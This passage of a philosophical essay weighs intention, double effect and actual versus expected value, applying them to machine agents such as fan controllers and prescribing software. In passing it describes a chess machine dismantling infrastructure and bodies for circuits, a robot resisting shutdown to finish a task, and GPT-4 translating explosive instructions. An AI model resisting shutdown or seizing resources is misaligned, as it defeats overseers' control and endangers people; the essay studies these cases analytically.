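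Mill seems to reject the claim. In *Utilitarianism* he wrote that someone who saves a drowning man does what is right, whether from duty or in the hope of payment. A clergyman, J. Llewelyn Davies, replied with the case of a tyrant who pulls an enemy out of the sea in order to torture him to death. In a footnote to the 1864 edition, Mill answered that Davies had confused motive with intention. "The morality of the action depends entirely upon the intention", he wrote, meaning what the agent wills to do. The motive is the feeling that makes the agent will it. A motive that does not change the act does not change its morality, though it may greatly change our opinion of the agent.

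Mill's reason for this is easier to reconcile with the claim than the sentence itself is. He says the tyrant's rescue of the drowning man is only the first step of a longer act, which is far worse than leaving him to drown. If the tyrant goes on to torture him, the two rescues have different outcomes, and a consequentialist can condemn the tyrant's rescue without referring to his intention. The case resembles that of Professor Procrastinate, who agrees to comment on a paper, which leads to a bad result because of what she does later.

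Mill and Moore disagree only if something stops the tyrant. Suppose a naval patrol boards his ship an hour after the rescue and frees the prisoner unharmed. The outcome is then about the same as if a kind stranger had pulled the man out. On Mill's wording the tyrant still acted wrongly, while on the actual-value view he acted rightly but deserves blame for what he was about to do. It is hard to believe that he ought to have left the man in the sea, which was the alternative to the rescue, so the second verdict is more plausible than it may sound.

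### The doctrine of double effect

Many philosophers think that intentions can make an act wrong even when its outcome is the best available. They often rely on the *doctrine of double effect*. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state it, an act is permissible if the agent intends its good effects, does not intend its bad effects as either an end or a means, and the good effects outweigh the bad ones.

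The standard illustration is a pair of bombing raids. A *terror bomber* kills 200 civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. A *tactical bomber* destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill 200 civilians who live beside it. Each raid shortens the war by a month, and the outcomes are otherwise equally good. Under the doctrine of double effect, the tactical raid may be permissible and the terror raid is not, whereas under the act-consequentialist formula either both are right or both are wrong.

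The simpler view that only intended consequences count is too lenient, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates. Carol notices that some meat is rotten but doesn't want to buy more, so she feeds it to her children and hopes it won't make them sick. They get sick, but she didn't intend that, so on this view she did nothing wrong. The doctrine of double effect avoids this result because saving the price of some meat doesn't outweigh the children's illness.

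People's reactions to some cases seem to fit the doctrine. In the *trolley problem*, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. Most people think it is reasonable to pull the lever. In the *loop* version, the side track rejoins the main track, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People typically judge pulling the lever to be less permissible here, even though the number of deaths is the same. A defender of double effect can explain the difference by pointing out that in the loop, hitting the man is the means of saving the five. A consequentialist has to say either that these judgments are mistaken or that people are responding to something else.

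In "Self-Defense" (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot whose superiors have ordered him to bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital. He asks us whether he may do it. Thomson thinks it would be very strange to reply that he may if he intends to hit the factory but not if he intends to kill the children. His question is about the war, the factory and the hospital, and she doubts that he could answer it by examining his own intentions.

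A defender can reply that the question was incomplete. "You may attack the factory, but you may not attack the children" is good advice because it specifies which plan the pilot may follow, and the two plans diverge as soon as something goes wrong. If cloud hides the factory but not the hospital, a pilot who plans to attack the factory turns back, while one who plans to attack the children does not. This is a good answer to Thomson, but it also supports the consequentialist, since the plans matter because they lead to different acts, some of which have much worse outcomes than others.

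T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), explains the appeal of double effect by distinguishing between using a moral principle to decide whether an act is permissible and using it to criticise how someone made a decision. A bomber who treats the deaths of children as a point in favour of a raid has decided badly, and we are right to be appalled by him, but it doesn't follow that his reasons make the raid impermissible. The raid may be permissible even for him if there is a factory worth destroying and the harm to civilians is not excessive, and it is impermissible for everyone if there is no military target.

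Thomson's and Scanlon's support on this point is more valuable because neither is a consequentialist. But their support doesn't extend to the terror raid itself. Scanlon thinks frightening civilians is not the kind of military advantage that can justify killing them. A consequentialist who accepted the invented figures above would have to value the month of peace equally however the bomber brought it about.

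Jonathan Bennett also raised a difficulty internal to the doctrine. The terror bomber needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the enemy surrenders. If they all stood up unhurt the day after the war, his plan would have worked just as well. So perhaps he doesn't intend their deaths, and the doctrine doesn't rule out his raid. Most defenders answer that the deaths are too close to what he does intend for us to separate them, but they then have to explain how close an effect must be to count as intended.

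### Anscombe's attack, and the case of lying

G. E. M. Anscombe introduced the word "consequentialism" in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958). She applied it to theories that rule out no act in advance, because anything might in principle be outweighed. She counted W. D. Ross as a consequentialist but not Mill, while most philosophers today would classify them the other way round.

Anscombe criticizes Sidgwick's proposal to count everything an agent foresees as intended. She thinks it led him to suppose that agents are equally responsible for an effect whether or not they wanted it. In her example, a man who supports a child might stop because he no longer wants to pay, or because he chooses to go to prison, where he cannot support the child, rather than do something disgraceful. If foreseen effects count in the same way as intended ones, he has to weigh the child's loss against the disgrace,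 and he may conclude that he should do the disgraceful thing. Anscombe thinks this is a corrupt way to reason.

She adds that if responsibility depends on what people foresee, they can excuse dreadful acts by showing that they didn't foresee the results. She holds that we are responsible for the bad consequences of our bad acts but get no credit for the good ones, and that we are not responsible for the bad consequences of our good acts.

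Anscombe's point about excuses doesn't apply to the actual-value view, on which a failure to foresee harm never makes an act right. Her positive view requires us to sort acts into good and bad before we look at their consequences, and consequentialists deny that we can. She didn't claim to have an argument that would move them. She wrote that she did not want to argue with anyone who thinks it an open question whether to have an innocent person executed, since "he shows a corrupt mind". In her example of the child, the child will go without support whether the man is selfish or in prison, and it seems callous to leave that out of the decision because he didn't want it to happen.

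Another challenge comes from acts that we define partly by the agent's intention. Suppose the owner of the grain store asks the manager whether any bats died, and she says no. She is lying if she saw the bodies, but only mistaken if she believes the bats flew away. The owner ends up with the same false belief either way, but most people think only the lie is wrong.

A consequentialist can accept that "lie" describes an act and an intention together, as "murder" does, and still deny that the intention makes the act wrong. Lies and honest mistakes usually cause different amounts of harm, because liars choose falsehoods that serve their own purposes and people who catch them stop trusting what they say. If a lie and a mistake had the same effects, including effects on trust and on the speaker, the consequentialist would judge them equally right or wrong.

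For consequentialists who think that false beliefs are bad in themselves, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a lie is an attempt to bring about something bad, so lying without a good reason is an attempt to do wrong. But if the owner doesn't believe the manager and nothing else comes of her answer, the attempt fails. The actual-value view then gives no reason to call the answer wrong, though we can still think badly of her for trying.

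### The victim's point of view

Caspar Oesterheld, in an essay on machine ethics for the website Reducing Suffering, argues that only the consequences of a machine's actions are morally interesting to us. The victims of an act, he says, do not care about the agent's inner thoughts, and only agents could care about those thoughts for their own sake. He thinks this familiar defence of consequentialism is even stronger for machines, because we would be building them to act well and all of us are potential victims.

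This is too simple as a claim about people. P. F. Strawson pointed out in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) that if someone treads on my hand, the pain may be the same whether it was an accident or a sign of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. A consequentialist can count the resentment as part of the outcome, and it may matter a good deal. The consequentialist must then argue that contempt the victim never discovers gives them no further grounds for complaint. That is more plausible, and seems especially so for the bats, who presumably don't know why the fans started.

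Oesterheld's second argument is that nobody can formalize the difference between intended and foreseen effects in a way that would apply to every machine. An artificial system may not represent causes and effects as people do. On a related point, Hibbard (2014) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that when a machine does something as a means to another result, this is properly described as an action rather than a "drive" or an "instrumental goal", the terms some writers use.

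He describes a machine whose only goal is to play chess as well as possible. It might take apart our infrastructure, and even our bodies, to build itself more circuits. He calls this behavior "unintended instrumental actions", and the designers certainly did not intend it. But if a machine's intentions depend on its *utility function*, the numerical measure of outcomes that it acts to increase, then this machine does intend to take things apart, as a means to better chess.

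### Formal definitions of intention

Researchers have since tried to make such statements exact. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the idea that someone who does an act intends an effect if they would not have done it had the act made no difference to that effect. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop this into a test that compares the agent's act with an alternative. The agent intends an effect of its act if the alternative would be just as good for the agent, provided that the effect was guaranteed to happen anyway. In symbols, for an act *a*, an alternative *b* and a set of effects Y:

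> U(*a*) ≤ U(*b*, with Y as it would be under *a*)

U is the agent's expected utility, calculated from its own utility function and its own beliefs about what causes what. Y must also be *minimal*, meaning no smaller set of effects would pass the test. When chance is involved, the full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each effect, but the grain store example doesn't require this.

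Suppose three fan controllers all start the fans but assign different values to the outcomes. The first assigns −100 to a fire and −5 to the deaths of the bats. The second assigns 0 to a fire and +5 to the deaths. The third assigns −100 to a fire and +5 to the deaths.

| Controller | Fans on | Fans off | Fans off, but no fire anyway | Fans off, but bats die anyway | Fans off, but both anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
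| First | −5 | −100 | 0 | −105 | −5 |
| Second | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | −100 | 0 | −95 | 5 |

If something else were certain to prevent the fire, the first controller would do better with the fans off (0 rather than −5), so it intends to prevent the fire. If the bats were going to die anyway, it would still do better with the fans on, so it doesn't intend their deaths. The second controller intends the bats' deaths but doesn't intend to prevent the fire.

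The third controller shows why the test has to consider sets of effects. Neither guarantee alone would let it do as well with the fans off, but the two together would, so it intends both effects. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes. None of these benefits alone would have been enough for her. She intends all three, but not the charity newsletter she also receives, because the set passes the test without it.

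This part of the definition may count too many effects as intended. The third controller would have started the fans even with no bats in the duct, since doing so would avoid a loss of 100. The bats' deaths are a bonus, so many people would hesitate to say that it started the fans *in order to* kill them.

Other results of the definition match ordinary usage better. It counts means as intended. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can finish fetching coffee intends to stay on, because it would not bother to resist if it were certain to stay on anyway. What an agent intends also depends on its beliefs. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car out of nervousness, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill anyone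 by running over the pedestrian.

Ward and colleagues also correct a fault in the 2018 definition, under which an agent intends the best result it considers possible among the things it is trying to affect. Suppose a program recommends videos and its utility depends on whether the user's screen keeps playing. The best result is for the user to fall asleep with the app running, which the program can't influence. Under the 2018 definition, the program intends the viewing only when the user falls asleep. Ward and colleagues instead hold that an agent can intend only what it believes its decision can cause.

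So Oesterheld was too pessimistic about whether anyone could formalize the distinction. Bennett's difficulty remains, but it is now easier to see where it arises. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply their definition to the loop case. If the model has separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man and whether he dies, the person who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death, whereas if a single variable covers both, the person intends the death. They conclude that intention depends on the model, including the choice of variables.

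An engineer who gave a machine a double-effect rule would therefore have to settle what counts as "too close" when choosing its variables. She could make a forbidden act permissible by splitting one variable in two, without changing anything for anyone the act affects. The act-consequentialist formula doesn't have this problem, because the outcome is equally bad for the man on the track however she models it.

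### Blame for an effect

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness without using intention at all. They ask how much more likely the agent's act made a bad effect than an alternative would have, and they reduce the result if the alternative was costly for the agent:

> degree of blameworthiness of *a* relative to *b* = max(0, P(effect if *a*) − P(effect if *b*)) × (N − extra cost of *b*) / N

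The person making the judgment chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any option. When N is large, cost is not much of an excuse. An agent's overall degree of blameworthiness for the effect is the highest figure that any alternative yields.

Suppose six people will die if someone leaves a lever alone. If she pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will have only a 0.2 probability of dying. If she doesn't pull it, even though pulling it has no cost, her blameworthiness is 0 for each of the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth. The cost term explains why we don't blame Bob much for Tom's death if Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life.

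By this measure, someone who diverts the trolley onto the side track is fully blameworthy for the one man's death, although the act saved five people and the agent didn't intend the death. If saving the houses is no excuse, the manager who wanted to save them is just as blameworthy for the bats' deaths as the one who hated bats. If Jones poisons Smith when someone else would certainly have had Smith killed anyway, Jones is not blameworthy for the death at all, even though he intended it.

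The formula measures how far an agent is answerable for one particular effect, whereas Moore asked whether it would be right to blame someone, which depends partly on what that person is likely to do in future. But on both accounts an agent can be blameworthy in connection with a right act, so neither implies that someone who deserves blame acted wrongly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do require intention for *praise*, and on their definition the manager who hated bats gets no praise for saving the houses.

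### Intention as evidence

A machine's intentions still matter to a consequentialist because they affect what it will do later. The first two controllers did the same thing on the night of the fire, but the second will leave the fans off if the grain overheats when the duct is empty, and it will start them on cool nights whenever there are bats to kill. The owner of the store can choose whether to keep her controller, and the outcome of keeping it includes everything it will do later. She may therefore be wrong to leave the second controller in charge, even if it was right for that controller to start the fans on the night of the fire.

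The owner can test which kind of controller she has. Ward and colleagues offer a version of their definition that refers only to behavior: a system intends an effect if it changes what it does once the effect is guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system always maximizes its utility function, however the environment changes, and departs from its usual behavior only when it would gain by doing so. The owner could feed the software a reading that the grain is already cool. If the fans stay off, preventing the fire was at least part of the aim. If they start anyway, she needs another explanation, which a second test with the duct empty might supply.

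An experiment with the video game CoinRun illustrates how a test can reveal what an artificial agent intends. In CoinRun, a player runs through a level and collects a coin, which is normally at the far right. Researchers trained one program only on levels with the coin there, and it learned to reach the end and pick up the coin every time. When they placed a coin directly in front of it, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Another program, trained on levels with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was. The two programs had behaved alike on ordinary levels, but Ward and colleagues conclude from the test that only the second intended to get the coin.

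The researchers also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4's answer was to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the answer changed to chewing the aspirin. This suggests that the first answer was intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped giving hints once the user said the word, but continued if the user said "apple".

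The result of a third test is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user claimed to have the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case it was in the same position as Louis with the pedestrian. Alternatively, it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 shifted its priorities from being helpful to being harmless.

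These were single exchanges with an early model, and they illustrate the method more than they establish what GPT-4 intended. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. If the model failed to recognise the instructions, it should refuse to translate other instructions once it can identify what they describe. If it recognised them and translated them anyway, anyone deciding whether to release it to the public has more reason to worry.

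## Actual, foreseeable and expected consequences

At the end of chapter V of *Ethics*, Moore addresses the objection he considers most serious. People hardly ever know for certain which of their options will turn out best. Someone may take all possible care and choose the option that the evidence favours, only for an unforeseeable accident to make it worse than one of the others. If actual consequences decide what is right, this person acted wrongly, and someone who deliberately picked what looked like a bad option acted rightly if an accident happened to make it the best. Moore admits that both verdicts may seem outrageous.

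He defends them with the distinction between wrongness and blame that he also applies to motives. He concludes that the careful person acted wrongly but is not to blame and may even deserve praise.

The objection has more force while the agent is still choosing. If all the evidence favours one option, we would tell the agent that he absolutely ought to take it, and it seems perverse to add that perhaps he ought to take another. Moore replies that we are often justified in saying things that are false, provided they were very probable. A neighbour can reasonably tell you on an ordinary Tuesday that the bakery is open, even if it is closed because the baker has just fallen ill. In the same way, we can reasonably tell the agent that he ought to take the option, even if that is false.

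### Five versions of the rule

Consequentialists who find this unconvincing can judge whether an act is right by a different set of consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses four cases to distinguish the options. In one, Alice meets a runaway teenager who asks for money to get home. She reasonably believes that a bus ticket will help, so she buys one and puts the runaway on the bus. The bus has a freak accident and the runaway dies.

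In each of the other three cases, a member of the same family serves rotten meat and somebody gets sick. Bob doesn't notice that the hamburger he feeds his children is rotten, though he easily could have by paying attention. His wife, Carol, knowingly serves rotten meat rather than buy more. Their son, Don, gives some to his little sister because he knows too little about food to realise that rotten meat is dangerous.

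| Consequences that count | Alice | Bob | Carol | Don |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Objectively likely | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Foreseeable by the agent | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Foreseen by the agent | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Intended by the agent | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |

Alice acted wrongly only under the version in the top row, and some critics think this result is absurd enough to refute that version. Its defenders call what she did "blameless wrongdoing". Under the bottom row, even Carol did nothing wrong, and under the row above it, Bob did nothing wrong because he wasn't paying attention. Anyone who wants to condemn Bob and Carol but not Alice has to choose between likely and foreseeable consequences. The choice depends on whether they also want to condemn Don, who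 fed his sister meat that was likely to make her sick but couldn't have known that.

Philosophers often call the top two versions "objective" and the bottom two "subjective". These labels are unreliable because some writers also use "subjective" for theories that rely on probabilities of any kind.

All five versions share the limitation that each consequence either counts or doesn't. But a one-in-a-million risk of a crash is still a risk, and a result with a probability of one half is neither likely nor unlikely. Expected value avoids this problem by weighting every possible outcome.

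### Expected value

To find the expected value of an option, take each outcome it might have, multiply the value of that outcome by its probability if the agent takes the option, and add up the results:

> EV(*a*) = P(O₁ | *a*) × V(O₁) + P(O₂ | *a*) × V(O₂) + … + P(Oₙ | *a*) × V(Oₙ)

An option's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities that the evidence supports. On the *expected-value view*, an option is right if and only if no available alternative has a higher expected value. On the *actual-value view*, an option is right if and only if no alternative would in fact have a better outcome. As Schwarz points out in *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*, what an agent ought to do in this second sense depends on all the facts, known and unknown.

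Suppose that getting the runaway home safely has a value of 50, the runaway's death has a value of −10,000, and the chance of a fatal crash is one in a million. Buying the ticket then has an expected value of about 49.99, since the risk of a crash lowers it by only about 0.01. If leaving the runaway on the street has an expected value of −20, Alice did the right thing on the expected-value view, despite the crash.

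Feldman (2006) warns in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* that the term "expected value" is slightly misleading, because it need not be the value that anyone expects. A fair coin toss that pays 10 for heads and nothing for tails has an expected value of 5, which is not a possible result.

### The drug case

In Alice's case, the option with the highest expected value was also the one most likely to be best. Donald Regan showed in 1980 that these can be different options, and Frank Jackson published the best-known example in 1991. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The values below are illustrative, and B and C are equally likely to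 be the cure.

| Option | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Drug B | 10 | −1,000 | −495 |
| Drug C | −1,000 | 10 | −495 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Almost everyone who discusses the case thinks that Jill ought to prescribe drug A. But she knows that A is not the best option, because one of the other two drugs is the cure and would do John more good. So on the actual-value view, she is certain to act wrongly if she prescribes A, and she can act rightly only by choosing a drug that is as likely to kill John as to cure him.

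Moore's reply that we are justified in telling someone "you ought to take this option" when it is probably the best one doesn't work here, because the probability that A is best is zero. On his view, "Jill ought to prescribe A" is certainly false, so he needs another explanation of why that statement seems so clearly correct.

The verdict doesn't depend on the odds being even. Even if Jill thought B was probably the cure, she would need to be more than 99.8 per cent sure for B's expected value to match drug A's 8.

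The same point holds outside medicine. *Multi-Dimensional Consequentialism and Risk* (Andrić and Tanyi 2015) discusses an example from Martin Peterson about climate policy. Doing nothing is worth 100 if the danger is unreal and −100 if it is real. Moderate spending is worth −10 if the danger is unreal and 10 if it is real. The most expensive policy is worth 1 either way. The expensive policy can't turn out best, but it has the highest expected value if the probability that the danger is unreal lies between 0.45 and 0.505.

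Peterson tries to accommodate both views by letting acts be right by degrees. Where risk is concerned, an act is right to the degree that it is likely to have the best outcome. Andrić and Tanyi point out that this gives a poor result in Jill's case. Prescribing either drug B or drug C is right to degree 0.5, while prescribing drug A, as she ought to, is right to degree 0.

### From the drug case to an argument

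In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Michael Zimmerman relied on Jill's case to reject the actual-value view. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Anyone in Jill's position who accepts the actual-value view must believe that prescribing drug A is wrong.
2. A conscientious doctor in that position would prescribe drug A.
3. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong.
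4. So a conscientious doctor in that position could not accept the actual-value view.
5. The correct account of what we ought to do is one that a conscientious person could accept.
6. So the actual-value view is not the correct account.

Feldman is not persuaded by such cases. In a 1986 book, he described one with the same structure and held that the doctor ought to prescribe the drug that would in fact be best. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, disagrees with him about what Jill ought to do but accepts that an example alone doesn't refute someone who lacks the usual reaction to it.

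In his 2006 paper, Feldman disputes a popular argument for preferring expected value to actual value, that people can calculate it and so use it to guide their actions. He imagines Dr Jill trying to do this in real life when choosing a drug for her patient. At least 24,000 prescription drugs are available in the United States, and different doses and combinations give her millions of options. Each option has thousands of possible outcomes, and she would need to assign each outcome a value and a probability. Her patient would be "dead and buried" before she finished. If defenders of expected value reply that rough estimates are enough, Feldman asks why defenders of actual value can't use rough estimates too.

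He is right that expected value is no easier to calculate. But if Jill makes a rough guess at which drug will actually be best, she will guess B or C, whereas a rough guess at which has the highest expected value will lead her to choose A. The drug case therefore gives a reason to care about expected value that does not depend on ease of calculation.

Another reply is that "ought" has more than one sense. Jill *objectively* ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure, and *subjectively* ought to prescribe A. Ordinary speech supports the distinction. In Mason's example, Jill later discovers that blood type determines which drug works, and says that the right thing would have been to prescribe B. Her patient can say, just as naturally, that she did the right thing by prescribing the safer drug. Zimmerman objects that Jill asked one question and wants one answer. Someone who accepts both senses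 can still tell her to act on the subjective one, but then the objective sense doesn't affect her decision and is useful mainly for learning from it afterwards.

Ingmar Persson suggests a compromise in *A Consequentialist Distinction between What We Ought to Do and Ought to Try* (2008). We ought to *do* what has the highest actual value, but we ought to *try* to do what has the highest expected value. Persson argues that a consequentialist can consistently accept both, even in a case like Jill's, where trying for the highest expected value most likely means missing the highest actual value. But trying is also something we do. If Jill's attempt to play safe is an act, the actual-value view ought to apply to it, and it would have been better for her to try to prescribe B. Persson therefore needs a reason to judge attempts by a different standard from other acts.

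Peter Graham, who defends the actual-value view, thinks that Jill ought to give drug A even though she knows it is wrong, because this avoids the risk of doing something much worse. Mason replies that we can weigh one wrong against another only if we know how much worse one is than the other. That means comparing amounts of badness, as we do on the expected-value view, so Graham's proposal differs from that view only in calling drug A "wrong".

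### Advice and ability

One consideration favours the actual-value view. Suppose Jill says that she ought to prescribe A, and a colleague who knows that B is the cure replies, "No, you ought to prescribe B." The colleague seems to be correcting Jill. But if what Jill ought to do depends on her own evidence, she is right and the colleague is mistaken.

Zimmerman says the colleague is telling a lie that morality requires. Mason finds this clumsy. She suggests that the colleague means "the evidence, from where I stand, points to B", and that Jill would respond by asking what the evidence is. This seems a better account of how advice works. Once Jill has the evidence, B has the higher expected value for her too, and the two views no longer disagree about what she should do.

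Another objection to the actual-value view is that it may require the impossible. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines a mediocre chess player who could bring about the best outcome only by beating the world champion Anatoly Karpov. The view seems to imply that she ought to beat him, even though she can't.

A defender of the actual-value view can answer that the player is able to make any legal move. If some series of moves would beat her opponent, she can physically play them, though she has no idea which they are. On this reply, the view requires her to do something she can do but doesn't know how to find. Whether that requirement is acceptable is much the same question as whether Jill ought to prescribe the right one of two bottles she can't tell apart.

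### Mason's defence of risk

Mason defends *prospectivism*, the view that the right option is the one it would be reasonable to choose given the agent's unavoidable ignorance. The expected-value view is the most common form of prospectivism, but Mason allows for others. For example, when the risks would fall mainly on one person, it might be more reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

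Mason's main argument concerns what consequentialists care about. She describes a tennis player with three strategies. One will win many points but lose the match. Of the other two, one will bring a resounding victory and the other a crushing defeat, but the player doesn't know which is which. The player ought to gamble, because only winning matters. Mason calls the view that morality is like this "bestness fetishism". But consequentialists care about how much good there is, so they value a partly cured patient far more than a dead one. An agent who cares about the amount of good has to take account of the risk of losing some of it.

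Mason also makes the point with an artificial decision-maker. A company that wants its investment programs to make as much money as possible would design them to choose the options with the best balance of gain and risk. It would be irrational to write a program that always chose the option with the best chance of the maximum possible gain. If the values in Jill's table are thousands of dollars and a program faces the same choice a thousand times, always taking the safe option earns $8 million, while guessing between the other two loses about $495 million.

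A believer in actual value can accept all of this as an account of how to invest or prescribe. The actual-value ranking also measures how much better one option is than another. If B is in fact the cure, A ranks just below it and C far below both, so it is unfair to accuse everyone who holds the view of caring only about which option is best. But Mason can reply that we already call the top option "best". If Jill agrees that B would have been best and that she ought to prescribe A, it is hard to see what she would add by calling A wrong.

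### Smith's parallel case

In *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011), Smith argues that Zimmerman's reasoning would count equally against his own view. In her example, a doctor, Harry, is treating Renee for a tremor. He can do nothing or prescribe one of two treatments, F and G. After any of the three, Renee might be cured or might lose the use of a limb, and Harry has no idea of the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague then tells him only that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value.

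| Option | What Renee might lose | Worst possible value | Highest expected value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Use of her right foot | −30 | No |
| Treatment F | Use of her left hand | −110 | Harry can't tell |
| Treatment G | Use of her right hand | −160 | Harry can't tell |

Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would do nothing, to avoid the risk of Renee losing a hand. But Harry knows that doing nothing is wrong on the expected-value view, just as Jill knows that drug A is wrong on the actual-value view. By Zimmerman's reasoning, we would have to reject the expected-value view too and replace it with *minimax*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. We would then have to reject minimax as well if we considered a doctor who doesn't know the worst possible results. Smith concludes that the argument is faulty and can't establish any of these standards.

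She also questions the premise that a conscientious person never does what she believes to be wrong. Zimmerman allows that such a person may *risk* doing wrong. Suppose Jill thinks there is a 0.9998 chance that the actual-value view is true, and so that prescribing A is wrong. Jill should still prescribe A, even if the chance rises to 0.99998. It would be strange if the last tiny step, from near certainty to belief, made it the wrong thing for a conscientious doctor to do.

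Harry's case is less clear than Jill's, because the colleague's remark gives him some reason to think that at least one treatment is not very dangerous. In Mason's clearer version, Jill has three treatments to choose from. One will probably cost the patient a foot, and of the other two, one cures and the other kills. A more reasonable doctor could work out from the same evidence which of those two to choose, but Jill can't. She knows that a reasonable agent would not choose the treatment that threatens the foot, but it would be reckless for her to pick either of the others.

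Mason accepts that this is a Jackson-style counterexample to her own view. She replies that a standard of rightness sets a goal, and that some agents' inability to see how to reach it is no objection to the standard. She acknowledges that Feldman defends the actual-value view in the same way. The drug case therefore can't be used to decide between the two views, and prospectivists have to rely on Mason's argument about amounts of good.

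Zimmerman took the problem seriously enough to change his view. The reviewer of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls Smith's challenge "beautiful" and the revision significant. Before her challenge, Zimmerman had already conceded in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?* (2006) that there may be no very helpful answer to someone who asks what to do when they don't know what they ought to do.

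Jill and Harry could always follow a rule that made rightness depend entirely on what the agent believes to be right, but the rule wouldn't help someone who is unsure what to believe. Someone who doesn't know whether keeping a promise matters more than doing good would learn only that they should do whatever they think is right.

### Whose probabilities count for a machine

Suppose the hospital replaces Jill with prescribing software. The actual-value view applies to the software unchanged, since an outcome is equally good or bad for John whoever chose the drug. The expected-value view requires probabilities, and there are at least three sets to choose from: the software's own, its designers', and those that the evidence supports.

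In the first case, the software is badly calibrated. If a system is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the events to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 occur. This software assigns a probability of 99.9 per cent to B being the cure, although the medical evidence supports only even odds. In the second case, John's file contains a blood test that identifies B as the cure, and the software has read it. In the third, the test is in the file but the software never opened it. The designers, who finished their work before John fell ill, considered B and C equally likely to be the cure.

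| Situation | Software's own probabilities | Designers' probabilities | Probabilities the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Drug B | Drug A | Drug A |
| Has read the test | Drug B | Drug A | Drug B |
| Hasn't opened the file | Drug A | Drug A | Depends on which evidence counts |

If the software's own probabilities count, overconfidence can make a reckless choice right. At 99.9 per cent confidence, drug B has an expected value of 8.99, just above drug A, so the software acts rightly when it risks John's life on a guess. The same problem arises for people. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Living with Uncertainty* describes a reviewer who has an unjustified bias against an author's work and believes he ought to write an inaccurate and inflammatory review. If his own beliefs determine what is right, he is obliged to write it. Jackson's theory is open to a similar objection.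 *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (Heydari Fard 2018) explains that the theory combines the correct ranking of outcomes with the agent's actual beliefs, however the agent came to hold them.

The designers' probabilities avoid this mistake if the designers know about the fault, but not if they share it. They also give the wrong answer when the software has learned something the designers didn't know. If a blood test has identified drug B as the cure for John, it would be absurd to call the drug wrong for him because nobody knew this when the software was written. The designers' probabilities are more relevant to their own act of releasing the software, which they had to judge on what they could find out at the time.

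The remaining option is to calculate expected value using the probabilities that the evidence supports. On this view, the overconfident software acts wrongly and the software that has read the test acts rightly. But an agent can still act rightly by luck. Feldman describes a doctor who has been drinking, keeps getting his sums wrong, and in frustration hands over the first bottle in his drawer. By chance, it is the drug with the highest expected value on the evidence in his manuals. The expected-value view implies that he did the right thing, although he is hardly free of blame. On the same view, software that chose drug A because of a programming error would also have acted rightly.

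In another of Feldman's cases, a careful doctor looks up the right figures, but a burst of solar radiation makes his pocket calculator give a wrong result, and he prescribes the wrong drug. His choice was right given his beliefs but wrong given the evidence. For software, whether the choice is right depends on where such a fault occurs. If a laboratory machine reports the wrong blood type and nobody has reason to doubt it, the evidence itself is misleading, and the software can rightly act on it. If the report is correct but the software multiplies wrongly, its choice is wrong, because the evidence supported a different one.

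### The agent that failed to look

The unopened file also raises the question of whether evidence counts if the agent could easily have had it. *What Kind of Perspectivism?* (2018) describes Zimmerman as holding that only the agent's present evidence matters. On this view, the software seems to have done nothing wrong, since without the test the odds are even and drug A has the highest expected value.

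It doesn't let the software off if opening the file is one of its options. Suppose that the delay costs John 0.1 and that one file in ten contains a test that identifies the cure. If the software looks first, it will prescribe the cure in one case out of ten and drug A in the rest:

> 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 = 8.1

This is more than the 8 the software gets by prescribing drug A straight away, so on its present evidence it ought to look. Looking is worthwhile unless fewer than one file in twenty contains such a test. Bob was in a similar position with the hamburger. If his evidence was that meat is sometimes bad and that checking takes a second, he ought to have checked, even though he had no evidence that this piece was rotten.

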